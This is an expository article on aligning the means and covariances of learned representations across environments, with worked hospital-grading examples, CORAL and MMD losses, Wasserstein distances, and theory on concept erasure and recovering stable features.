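# Aligning the mean and the covariance of learned representations across environments

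## What is aligned, and how

Moment alignment is a family of machine learning techniques for models that must work on data from several sources. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the averages, spreads and correlations of those numbers tend to change when the data come from another hospital, camera or dialect. A classifier trained on one source then makes more mistakes on another. Alignment makes some of these statistics match across sources. The simplest form matches the averages (first moments), and a more demanding form also matches the spreads and correlations (second moments).

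### A classifier moved between two hospitals

Pathologists grade some tumours with immunohistochemistry, a staining method that makes a chosen protein visible in tissue. The grade for one protein, HER2, helps decide a patient's treatment. In *Input- and Feature-Space Correction for Cross-Hospital IHC Grading*, Lee, Gallardo and Kanan (2026) trained classifiers at one institution to assign these grades, then used them at another. They passed each small image tile through a large pathology model with fixed weights, which returned 1,024 or 2,560 numbers depending on which of two models they used. A linear classifier then mapped those numbers to a grade of 0, 1 or 2.

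Institutions process and stain tissue differently and use different scanners, and these differences affect the numbers. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*. They ran 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals through a similar fixed model, then tried to guess each slide's hospital from the 15 slides with the most similar numbers. They were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing the largest hospital. A grading boundary fitted at hospital A can therefore be in the wrong place for hospital B, even for tissue that a pathologist would grade the same.

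Lee and colleagues assumed that the developer has graded tiles from A but only ungraded tiles from B. Alignment uses the distribution of B's numbers, which the developer can estimate from ungraded tiles even though those tiles cannot show where the right boundary lies at B.

### The terms, in two features

An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets for distribution shifts, an environment is one camera trap, one hospital or one batch of laboratory experiments, depending on the dataset. The representation of an input is the vector $z$ of the network's activations at a chosen layer, and each coordinate of $z$ is a feature. The head is the last part of the network, usually one linear layer, which turns the representation into a prediction. In the grading example, the fixed pathology model computes the representation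 and the linear classifier is the head.

Suppose a representation has two features, one that grows with the amount of stain in a tile and one that grows with the density of cell nuclei. At hospital A, their means are 10 and 6. The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The variances at A are 4 and 1, so the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when the features tend to rise together. At A it is 1.2. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and is 0.6 here.

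At hospital B the means are 13 and 5, the variances 9 and 1, and the covariance −1.8, so the correlation is −0.6. Heavily stained tiles tend to be dense in nuclei at A and sparse at B. A covariance matrix holds all these second moments at once, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere:

$$C_A=\begin{pmatrix}4 & 1.2\\ 1.2 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C_B=\begin{pmatrix}9 & -1.8\\ -1.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

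Correlations between features can differ across environments for ordinary reasons. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016), in *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of Western films. Most people in them wear hats, so a "head" feature and a "hat" feature may be more strongly correlated than in other pictures.

### Three levels of correction

Write $s$ for the source environment, which has labels, and $t$ for the target, where the model has to work. Their means are $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$. Mean alignment subtracts one mean and adds the other:

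$$\hat z = z-\mu_s+\mu_t.$$

With A as source and B as target, every tile from A moves by (3, −1), which shifts the cloud of points without changing its shape. Lee and colleagues then trained the head on the moved tiles with their original grades. Vanchhay and colleagues instead subtracted each hospital's mean from its own data, so that all five clouds centred on zero. This variant needs no designated target and works for any number of environments. Afterwards, a slide's hospital could still be predicted correctly from its 15 nearest slides 71% of the time, so the means accounted for much of the difference between hospitals, but far from all of it.

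Per-feature standardization also rescales each feature. With $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ for the vectors of standard deviations, and the division and multiplication done feature by feature,

$$\hat z = \frac{z-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\,\sigma_t+\mu_t.$$

In the example, the correction stretches the first feature by a factor of 1.5 and leaves the second feature's scale unchanged. The means and variances now match B's, but the correlation is still 0.6, while B's is −0.6. A linear head is sensitive to this difference. For example, a head that adds the two features would produce scores with a variance of 13.6 on the corrected tiles from A and 6.4 on the tiles from B.

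Removing that last discrepancy takes a matrix. Whitening multiplies the centred source features by $C_s^{-1/2}$, the inverse of the matrix square root of their covariance; afterwards every feature has variance 1 and no two features correlate. Recolouring multiplies the result by $C_t^{1/2}$, which puts in the target's variances and correlations:

$$\hat z = C_t^{1/2}\,C_s^{-1/2}(z-\mu_s)+\mu_t.$$

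The covariance of $\hat z$ is $C_t^{1/2}C_s^{-1/2}\,C_s\,C_s^{-1/2}C_t^{1/2}=C_t$, as intended. Because the formula also replaces the mean, it performs mean-and-covariance alignment.

| Features | Means | Variances | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, uncorrected | 10, 6 | 4, 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A after mean alignment | 13, 5 | 4, 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| A after per-feature standardization | 13, 5 | 9, 1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
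| A after whitening and recolouring | 13, 5 | 9, 1 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Hospital B | 13, 5 | 9, 1 | −1.8 | −0.6 |

Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, advise against whitening both environments without recolouring, because source and target data are likely to occupy different subspaces of the feature space. They also found that moving the source to the target worked better than the reverse. They tentatively suggest that this is because the head then trains on both the source's labels and the target's structure. This approach requires training a new head for each target.

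The third level also needs far more data than the first two. A set of 1,024 features has 1,024 means and 1,024 standard deviations to estimate, but its covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries. Lee and colleagues had at most about 750 ungraded target tiles to estimate these from. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than features has no inverse, and many of its entries are mostly noise. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal. Sun and colleagues (2015) add 1 to every diagonal entry of both matrices, which makes the match approximate and lets the procedure fit into four lines of code. Lee and colleagues also tried a shrinkage estimate, which pulls the noisy matrix towards a simpler one.

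### The same corrections as training losses

The formulas so far act on features that already exist. The alternative is to train the network so that its features agree in the first place, by adding a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts against accuracy on the labelled data. For mean alignment the penalty is the squared distance between the two mean vectors,

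$$\mathcal L_{\text{mean}}=\lVert \mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2,$$

which equals 9 + 1 = 10 for the two hospitals of the example. This is the simplest case of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that compares averages after a transformation that a "kernel" function specifies. With a linear kernel there is no transformation, and only the means count.

The CORAL loss, short for correlation alignment, compares covariance matrices:

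$$\mathcal L_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_s-C_t\rVert_F^2 .$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and the squared Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The entries of $C_A-C_B$ are −5, 3, 3 and 0, so the loss is 43/16, or about 2.7. Per-feature standardization would reduce it only to 1.6, because the whole difference in covariance remains.

A network that maps every input to the same point minimizes both penalties, because its means are equal and its covariances are zero in every environment, but no head can classify inputs from that representation. The classification loss guards against this as long as $\lambda$ stays moderate. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, used 0.25 for the mean penalty. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, chose the weight so that the classification loss and the covariance penalty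 were about the same size at the end of training.

These works also introduced the two ideas to deep networks. Tzeng and colleagues introduced the mean penalty in December 2014, on a narrow 256-feature layer added near the top of an image classifier. Whitening and recolouring followed in November 2015 as a separate step between a trained network and its classifier. In 2016 Sun and Saenko turned covariance alignment into a loss, so that the features could change during training. Kate Saenko is an author of all three papers.

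### What "CORAL" means

The name now covers methods that match different things, and it is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a result that carries it.

The Deep CORAL loss of 2016 compares only covariances. Sun and Saenko subtract the mean inside their covariance formula, so adding 100 to every feature at one hospital would not change the loss. They contrast their method with that of Tzeng and colleagues, which "aligns sample means only", and do not add that method's penalty to their own loss. The derivation of the linear method of 2015 assumes that normalization has already brought both environments to zero mean, so the means match because of that normalization rather than the covariance step.

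Later benchmark code put the means back in. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, released DomainBed, a widely used test bench for such methods, and they describe its CORAL as matching "the mean and covariance of feature distributions". *WILDS* does the same. The module *experiments.algorithms.deepCORAL*, whose penalty function comes from DomainBed with small adaptations, makes the arithmetic visible. It computes the average squared difference between the mean vectors, computes the average squared difference between the covariance matrices, and returns the sum:

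$$\frac1d\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2+\frac1{d^2}\lVert C_s-C_t\rVert_F^2 .$$

For the two hospitals this gives 5 + 10.75 = 15.75, compared with 2.7 for the original loss, so a value of $\lambda$ tuned for one version does not carry over to the other. More importantly, a benchmark score for this kind of "CORAL" reflects mean and covariance alignment together, so the contribution of the covariance part cannot be determined from it. Other libraries have kept the original loss. For example, the *coral loss* in pytorch_adapt compares only covariances and divides by $4d^2$.

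Another variant is the uncentred second moment, which is the average of $zz^\top$ without first subtracting the mean. It equals $C+\mu\mu^\top$, so it mixes the mean and the covariance, and two environments can agree on it while differing in both. For example, a single feature with mean 0 and variance 25 has the same uncentred second moment as one with mean 4 and variance 9. The Deep CORAL loss in *Source code for skada.deep._divergence*, by Gnassounou, Flamary and colleagues, has an option, off by default, to skip the centring.

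Sun and colleagues (2015) note that MMD with the kernel $(1+x^\top y)^2$ is similar to the CORAL objective. Expanding the kernel shows that the squared MMD equals $2\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2$ plus the squared Frobenius distance between the uncentred second moments, so it is zero only when both the means and the covariances agree. This makes it closer to the DomainBed version of CORAL, which also aligns both, than to Deep CORAL.

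### When alignment happens, and what data it needs

A training penalty shapes the whole network, so a developer has to choose it before or during training, but a closed-form correction can be applied afterwards. Lee and colleagues kept the large model fixed and retrained only the head for each new target. Vanchhay and colleagues trained their models on centred features from the start, so a new hospital only had to supply its own mean, and even the head needed no retraining. Ten unlabelled slides were enough to estimate that mean, though a typical slide contributed over 3,000 image patches. If the head is linear, a developer can correct its weights $w$ once instead of applying a correcting matrix $A$ to every representation $z$, because $w^\top(Az)=(A^\top w)^\top z$. Sun and colleagues recommend this when there are few classifiers and many target examples.

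None of these corrections uses target labels, but all of them require knowing which environment each example came from. The original versions also require some unlabelled target data, a setting called unsupervised domain adaptation. Such data are often plentiful. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) adds 819,120 unlabelled photographs from 3,215 camera traps to a wildlife dataset with about 130,000 labelled training images. Unlabelled photographs are easier to obtain because they do not need an expert to identify the species. All the moments here are pooled over the classes, which causes problems when class frequencies differ between environments.

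In domain generalization, the developer has labelled data from several training environments but no data from the target. The penalty is therefore computed between pairs of training environments, and the module adapted from DomainBed averages it over every pair in a batch. This approach assumes that features that agree across the training hospitals will also agree at the next one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method in this setting has to make some assumption of this kind.

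Two other training methods are the standard comparisons. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the pooled data and aligns nothing. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn a representation on which the same linear head is optimal in every training environment. It does not directly constrain means or covariances, so the representations of data from two hospitals can differ in both and still satisfy it.

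## Theory: what equal means and equal covariances guarantee

### Averages that equal moments fix

A linear function of a representation $z$ has the form $b+w^\top z$, where $b$ is a constant and $w$ contains one weight for each feature. Its average over an environment is $b+w^\top\mu$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $z$ in that environment. If two environments have equal means, every linear function therefore has the same average in both. The reverse also holds, since each feature is itself a linear function.

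A quadratic function also contains products of pairs of features. If a symmetric matrix $A$ holds the weights of those products, the average is

$$\mathbb E[\,b+w^\top z+z^\top A z\,]=b+w^\top\mu+\mu^\top A\mu+\operatorname{tr}(AC),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(AC)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $AC$. Only the mean and the covariance appear on the right, so mean-and-covariance alignment fixes the average of every quadratic function. Covariance alignment alone does not, because of the terms in $\mu$.

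Both facts hold for any distribution with finite variances, Gaussian or not. But they don't apply to a classifier's error rate, which is the average of a function that jumps between 0 and 1 and is therefore neither linear nor quadratic.

One example will serve for most of what follows. Two environments each produce two Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1. The features have correlation 0.8 in the first environment and −0.8 in the second. Mean alignment and per-feature standardization change nothing here, because the means and variances already agree. Yet the environments are easy to tell apart. Two such features have the same sign with probability

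$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\rho,$$

which is 79.5% for $\rho=0.8$ and 20.5% for $\rho=-0.8$. Guessing the environment from the sign of the product $z_1z_2$ is therefore right 79.5% of the time, and if the environments are equally common, no other rule does better.

This figure also limits how far a classifier's performance can change. In *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation*, Zellinger, Moser and Saminger-Platz (2020) compare a fixed classifier's error rates in two environments that share a labelling rule. They prove that the largest difference, over all possible labelling rules, is half the total area between the two densities (their $L^1$ distance). This maximum equals twice the best guessing accuracy minus one. In the example it is 59 percentage points, even though every mean and variance agrees.

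### What a linear predictor can recover

A common test of an alignment is to train a second predictor to guess the environment from the representation. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), a paper about removing a concept such as gender from a representation, shows when a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess. With environments in place of concepts, the theorem is that all environments have the same mean representation if and only if no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. A loss is convex if its graph never bends downwards, as with squared error and the logistic loss.

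One direction of the proof needs only Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Write $\ell(s,e)$ for the loss of a score $s$ when the true environment is $e$. Then, within each environment,

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(b+w^\top z,\,e)\,\big|\,e\big]\;\ge\;\ell(b+w^\top\mu_e,\,e).$$

If every $\mu_e$ equals $\mu$, the right-hand side is the loss of the constant guess $b+w^\top\mu$. So for every linear predictor, some constant guess does at least as well.

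For the other direction, take two environments and the logistic loss, and let the second environment supply a share $p$ of the data. The best constant guess is the probability $p$, where the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is $p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_2)$. If the means differ, a small step in the direction $\mu_2-\mu_1$ lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not optimal.

So in the correlation example, logistic regression with unlimited data learns weights of zero and gives every input a probability of one half. Belrose and colleagues also tested this on the language model BERT by removing the difference in means between biographies of men and women from its last layer. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

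The theorem does not extend to accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. Let a single feature follow $N(0,1)$ in one environment and $N(0,4)$ in the other. The means agree, so a logistic regression trained to predict the environment learns nothing. But the rule "second environment if the feature exceeds 1.36" is right for 91.3% of inputs from the first environment and 24.8% from the second, or 58% on average. A rule that checks both tails reaches 66%. In the correlation example, the best linear rule thresholds the sum $z_1+z_2$ and is right 62% of the time.

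The theorem does not cover rankings either. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, when the group means are equal. For instance, suppose a feature is always 0 in one environment, while in the other it is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, but the second environment scores higher 75% of the time. The paper adds that, with equal means, a linear probe fitted to optimality with the logistic loss still has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on its fitting data. An audit that relies on such a probe can therefore miss differences that another linear rule would exploit.

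*Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* (2022) shows that if two groups have equal means and equal covariances, no discriminator with a quadratic kernel can predict the group. The theorem of Belrose and colleagues gives the same conclusion for convex losses, because a quadratic predictor is linear once every product $z_iz_j$ is added to the features. The caveat about accuracy also applies here.

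### How a covariance difference becomes a mean difference

A deep network applies nonlinear functions between its layers, and these turn differences in spread into differences in average. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the next layer computes $\max(0,\,z_1+z_2)$ in the correlation example. The sum has mean 0 in both environments, but its variance is $1+1+2\rho$, which is 3.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. When the input to a ReLU is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the output has mean $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the average outputs are 0.757 and 0.252.

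After this one layer the means differ, so by the theorem a linear predictor can now recover some information about the environment. Four units are enough for a linear head to reach the full 79.5%. The ReLUs of $z_1+z_2$ and $-(z_1+z_2)$ add up to $|z_1+z_2|$, and the ReLUs of $z_1-z_2$ and $-(z_1-z_2)$ add up to $|z_1-z_2|$. The head can subtract the second sum from the first, and the difference is positive exactly when $z_1$ and $z_2$ have the same sign.

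The choice of layer therefore matters as much as the choice of moment. Aligning the means before the ReLUs leaves the difference in correlation intact for later layers to use. Aligning them after the ReLUs is a stronger constraint, because it applies to the averages of nonlinear functions of the earlier features. If the averages agreed for every possible ReLU unit, with any weights and any offset, the two distributions would have to be identical. A real layer has finitely many units, so it enforces only some of these equalities. At the last layer before a linear head, no later nonlinearity can turn a covariance difference into a mean difference, and the remaining risk lies in the head's own errors.

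### What a linear head loses

Equal means guarantee the same average score in every environment, but accuracy also depends on how much scores vary around that average. Suppose a feature is normally distributed within each class, with class means of +1 and −1, and a head predicts the class from its sign. If the standard deviation within each class is 1, the head is right 84.1% of the time. In another environment with the same class means but a standard deviation of 2, it is right 69.1% of the time.

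Covariance alignment cannot undo this loss. Rescaling the feature shrinks the class means along with the noise and leaves every input on the same side of zero. The classes overlap more in the second environment, and no correction of the features can remove that overlap.

When features are correlated, there is more lost accuracy to recover. Let the pair from the running example be the noise within each class, and let the class add 1 to the first feature or subtract 1 from it. The second feature contains no information about the class by itself, but it helps cancel the noise in the first. In the environment with correlation 0.8, the best head computes $z_1-0.8z_2$ and is right 95.2% of the time. In the environment with correlation −0.8, the same head adds noise where it used to cancel it, and its accuracy falls to 72.1%. A head trained there would compute $z_1+0.8z_2$ and reach 95.2% again.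 The class means and the variances are identical in the two environments, so the loss comes entirely from the change in correlation.

### The distance between two Gaussians

The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared distance by which one has to move the points of one to produce the other. For two Gaussians it has a closed form:

$$W_2^2=\underbrace{\lVert\mu_s-\mu_t\rVert^2}_{\text{means}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(C_s+C_t-2\big(C_s^{1/2}C_tC_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)}_{\text{covariances}}.$$

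Mean alignment removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If we treat hospitals A and B from the earlier example as Gaussians, the mean term is 10 and the covariance term is 2.29, so mean alignment removes 81% of the squared distance. Per-feature standardization reduces the remaining 2.29 to 1.34. In the correlation example, the mean term is zero, and neither correction reduces the covariance term of 1.6.

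Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived the smallest corrections that achieve each level of alignment, with a view to steering the text that language models produce. Among all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that make the means equal, the one that moves points least on average is the plain shift by $\mu_t-\mu_s$. If the covariances must agree too, and both have full rank, the smallest change is

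$$\hat z=T(z-\mu_s)+\mu_t,\qquad T=C_s^{-1/2}\big(C_s^{1/2}C_tC_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}C_s^{-1/2}.$$

For Gaussians this is also the map that attains the Wasserstein distance, a result that Singh and colleagues trace to Knott and Smith (1984). It removes both terms at once. In the correlation example,

$$T=\tfrac13\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

which shrinks the sum $z_1+z_2$ by a factor of 3 and stretches the difference $z_1-z_2$ by the same factor.

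Whitening and recolouring also produces the target's covariance, but in general it moves points further because it can include a rotation. Infinitely many matrices turn one covariance into another, and we cannot tell from the moments which one corresponds to the real change between environments. The example with correlated noise shows how much the choice of matrix can matter. Suppose a developer has labels only where the correlation is 0.8, maps those data to the pooled moments of the other environment, and retrains the head.

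| Map applied to the labelled data | Mean and covariance match the target | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 72.1% |
| Smallest-change map $T$ | Yes | 76.2% |
| Whitening and recolouring | Yes | 80.5% |
| Reversing the sign of the second feature | Yes | 95.2% |

Three of these maps achieve a perfect match, but only one restores full accuracy. The other two also mix the class signal into the second feature, where the target has none. A developer cannot tell which map is right without labels from the target or some knowledge of what changed.

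The Wasserstein distance also depends on the units of the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 raises the squared distance in the correlation example from 1.6 to 160. Gharib, Hartmann and Klami (2025), in *Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings*, avoid this by placing both moments in a single matrix,

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}C+\mu\mu^\top&\mu\\ \mu^\top&1\end{pmatrix},$$

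and comparing environments through the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $P_s^{-1}P_t$. Their distance is $\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i\log^2\lambda_i}$. It is about 2.2 in the example, before and after the change of units. They also connect a cheaper variant, which uses only the largest and smallest eigenvalues, to a bound on the target error. The choice of distance affects how a training penalty weighs a mean difference against a covariance difference. It makes no difference to what a perfect match guarantees, since each of these distances is zero only when both moments agree.

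### What the covariance misses

A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so two Gaussians that match in both are identical. Other distributions can match in both and still be very different. For example, a standard normal feature and a coin flip that gives +1 or −1 both have mean 0 and variance 1, so every quadratic function has the same average under both. But a rule that guesses a value came from the coin flip if it lies within 0.1 of +1 or −1, and from the normal otherwise, is right about 95% of the time. For non-Gaussian data, the Gaussian formula above gives only a lower bound on the squared Wasserstein distance. In this example it gives 0, while the true value is 0.40.

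Adding the third moment does not help here, because symmetry makes it zero for both features. The fourth moment, the average of $z^4$, is 3 for the normal feature and 1 for the coin flip. The average output of a single ReLU also differs, at 0.40 for the normal feature and 0.50 for the coin flip.

*HoMM* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) argues that the features of deep networks are too far from Gaussian for their mean and covariance to describe them adequately. It extends the alignment loss to moments of any order and tests the third and fourth. The moment of order $p$ is an array with one entry for every combination of $p$ features. The first-order loss is the linear MMD, and the second-order loss is covariance matching if the features have mean zero. With 128 features, the third-order array has about 2 million entries and the fourth-order array about 268 million. Chen and colleagues therefore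 compute moments within small groups of features, or compare a random sample of entries, and report that as few as 1,000 sampled entries can be enough. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) instead uses a kernel that covers moments of all orders, and so compares entire distributions.

How well a network can exploit differences beyond the mean and covariance may depend on how long it has trained. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports tests on synthetic images that share the class means and covariances of real images but are otherwise as random as possible. Early in training, networks classify largely by those means and covariances. Later they become sensitive to higher-order statistics, and their loss on the synthetic images rises again. These tests concern differences between classes in the input. If networks learn differences between environments in the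 same order, matching the mean and covariance would constrain them most at the start of training.

Matching covariances can also introduce new differences between environments. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so images occupy a cube in pixel space. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) points out that applying a different covariance-matching matrix to each class turns this cube into boxes with different slants, and a sufficiently expressive network may identify the class from the shape of its box. The same could happen with one matrix per environment. Recent work on erasing concepts treats matching the first two moments as a preliminary step. The fullest variant of the method in *MANCE* (2026) removes mean differences, then the leading covariance differences, before starting its main nonlinear procedure. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable edit can prevent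 every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

### Matching the moments that the loss needs

Despite the failures above, matching only some moments can be enough if those moments determine the errors of the models under consideration. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) make this precise with a theorem in *Entropic Projection Alignment*. Their method reweights source examples in tabular data, but the theorem applies to any two distributions.

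Suppose the functions $\Phi(z)=(\phi_1(z),\dots,\phi_k(z))$ have equal averages in the two environments. Using $\phi_i(z)=z_i$ matches the means, and adding all products $z_iz_j$ also matches the covariances. For any two models $f$ and $h$ in the family the developer might use, define their disagreement as $g(z)=\ell(f(z),h(z))$, the loss of one when the other supplies the label. If every such $g$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the $\phi_i$, then any two models have the same average disagreement in both environments. If the loss also satisfies the triangle inequality, the error of any model in the family differs between the environments by at most $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that a single model in the family can achieve on both. Because $\lambda$ depends on the labels, which alignment does not affect, it is large and the guarantee is weak when the two environments need incompatible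 labelling rules.

For linear models with squared error, the disagreement is $((w_1-w_2)^\top z)^2$, which is quadratic in $z$, so its expectation depends only on the mean and covariance of $z$. Matching both across environments therefore guarantees equal expected disagreement, while matching only the means does not. This is the clearest case in which the theory requires matching second moments but no higher ones. Squared error violates the triangle inequality, but root-mean-square error satisfies it, so the argument holds for the latter.

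By contrast, equal means give no guarantee for threshold classifiers. Amoukou and colleagues compare an environment with values ±1 to another with values ±2, so both means are zero. Classifiers with thresholds at −1.5 and 1.5 disagree about every point in the first environment and about none in the second.

Between these extremes lies approximate fit. If a weighted sum of the $\phi_i$ plus a constant approximates each disagreement function to within $\eta$ everywhere, average disagreements can differ between environments by at most $2\eta$. If the moments themselves still differ by a vector $\Delta$, the limit becomes

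$$B\lVert\Delta\rVert+2\eta,$$

where $B$ bounds the size of the weights in the approximation. A training penalty rarely reaches zero, and the first term is the price of what it leaves over.

The same reasoning applies to any function, including a ReLU, and shows how much matching each moment helps. Suppose the input to the ReLU lies between −1 and 1. The best linear approximation is off by at most 1/4, so with equal means the averages after the ReLU can still differ by up to 1/2. The best quadratic approximation is off by at most 1/16, so equal means and variances reduce the largest possible difference to 1/8. Both limits are attainable. For the first, compare a feature that is always 0 with one that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Both have mean 0, but their averages after the ReLU are 0 and 1/2.

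No polynomial of any degree approximates 0–1 loss uniformly well, because a continuous function must miss a jump of height 1 by at least 1/2 somewhere. Amoukou and colleagues instead match histograms. If the bins have width at most $\delta$ and the densities never exceed $M$, the average disagreement between threshold classifiers on one feature can differ between environments by at most $4M\delta$. In practice they use ten bins for each feature and ten for the model's prediction. In the correlation example, each feature has the same distribution in both environments, so only the bins for the prediction could detect the difference, and they would if the model used the sum $z_1+z_2$.

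### Bounds for smooth distributions

The other way to get a guarantee is to restrict the distributions instead of the models. Zellinger and colleagues ask when a close match in finitely many moments forces the whole densities to be close. They assume that features lie between 0 and 1, and that each density is smooth and has nearly the highest entropy its moments allow. Entropy measures how spread out a density is, and each density's entropy may fall short of the maximum for its moments by at most $\varepsilon$. The density that reaches this maximum has no structure beyond those moments.

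Their theorem uses moments of each feature up to order $m$. If the moment vectors $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ are close enough to begin with, then

$$\lVert p-q\rVert_{L^1}\le\sqrt{2C}\,\lVert\mu_p-\mu_q\rVert_1+\sqrt{8\varepsilon},\qquad C=2e^{(3m-1)/2}.$$

Adding the source error and a term for the best joint model, much like $\lambda$ above, gives a bound on the target error. The densities must be smooth because sharply peaked densities can have nearly equal moments but almost no overlap. For example, this happens with two normal distributions that have means 0.50 and 0.51 and standard deviation 0.001.

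The theorem's conditions are demanding. The constant $C$ grows exponentially with the number of moments. For $m=2$, only the uniform density satisfies the smoothness condition, so the theorem as stated gives no guarantee for means and variances alone. Zellinger and colleagues note that the smoothness condition can be loosened, but the constants then become more complicated. In their worked example, with five moments, five features and a small one-layer network, the guarantee requires 6.3 billion examples from each environment.

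The theorem also covers only features that depend weakly on one another, because its moments contain no products of different features. If two Gaussian features have a correlation of 0.8, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.51, however one rescales each feature to fit between 0 and 1. The term $\sqrt{8\varepsilon}$ then exceeds 2, the largest possible $L^1$ distance. The theorem also doesn't apply to features taken directly after a ReLU, because many of them are exactly zero and their distribution therefore has no density.

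## Theory: how many environments are needed to find the stable features

The guarantees above assume a representation whose moments already agree. Where moments disagree, the differences can reveal which features a model should avoid. A stable feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a shortcut feature predicts the label in the training environments but changes or fails elsewhere. For example, if a hospital sends its most serious cases to a newer scanner, that scanner's colours predict a high grade there but not at the next hospital. A developer without data from the next hospital can recognize a shortcut only by how it varies among the training hospitals. The number of training hospitals needed depends on whether the developer compares means or covariances.

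### A model with stable and shortcut features

Most of this theory uses a model from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020). The label $y$ is +1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. Each example has $r$ stable features $u$ and $q$ shortcut features $v$, all Gaussian and independent of one another given the label:

$$u\mid y\sim N(y\,m,\ \sigma^2 I),\qquad v\mid y\sim N(y\,m_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

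The mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the stable features are the same everywhere, while $m_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment $e$. The developer never sees $u$ and $v$ separately, only the representation

$$z=Au+Bv.$$

The unknown matrices $A$ and $B$ are the same in every environment. Together they form an invertible matrix, so the mixing loses no information. The goal is to find the best predictor that uses only $u$. This predictor is linear, with weights $2m/\sigma^2$ on the stable features, and is equally accurate in every environment.

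The useful moments in this model are class-conditional, meaning they are computed within one class. If both classes are equally common, the two class means cancel and the pooled mean of $z$ is zero in every environment, so aligning the pooled means would have no effect.

A small example has one stable feature $u$, with mean 1 in the positive class and variance 1, and two shortcuts, $v_1$ and $v_2$. The mixing gives $z_1=u+v_1$, $z_2=v_1+v_2$ and $z_3=v_2$. The combination $z_1-z_2+z_3$ equals $u$, but the developer has to discover this from the moments of the positive class.

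| Environment | Mean of $v_1, v_2$ | Variance of each shortcut | Mean of $z_1, z_2, z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 1 | 3, 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2 | 4 | 1, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 1 | 3, 4, 2 |

### Finding the shortcuts from class means

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, propose two algorithms for this task. ISR-Mean uses only the class means. In environment $e$, the positive class has mean $\bar z_e=Am+Bm_e$. Subtracting the average over environments cancels the stable part:

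$$\bar z_e-\bar z=B(m_e-\bar m).$$

Every remaining difference therefore comes from shortcuts. The algorithm next applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies, to the $E$ class means. The covariance matrix of these means is

$$\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\bar z_e-\bar z)(\bar z_e-\bar z)^\top=BMB^\top,\qquad M=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(m_e-\bar m)(m_e-\bar m)^\top.$$

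If $M$ has full rank, the class means do not vary along a direction $p$ (that is, $p$ has eigenvalue zero) exactly when $B^\top p=0$. Then $p^\top z=p^\top Au$, which contains no shortcut. ISR-Mean projects all the data onto the $r$ independent directions of this kind and trains an ordinary linear head on the result. With exact moments, this head is the best predictor based on the stable features.

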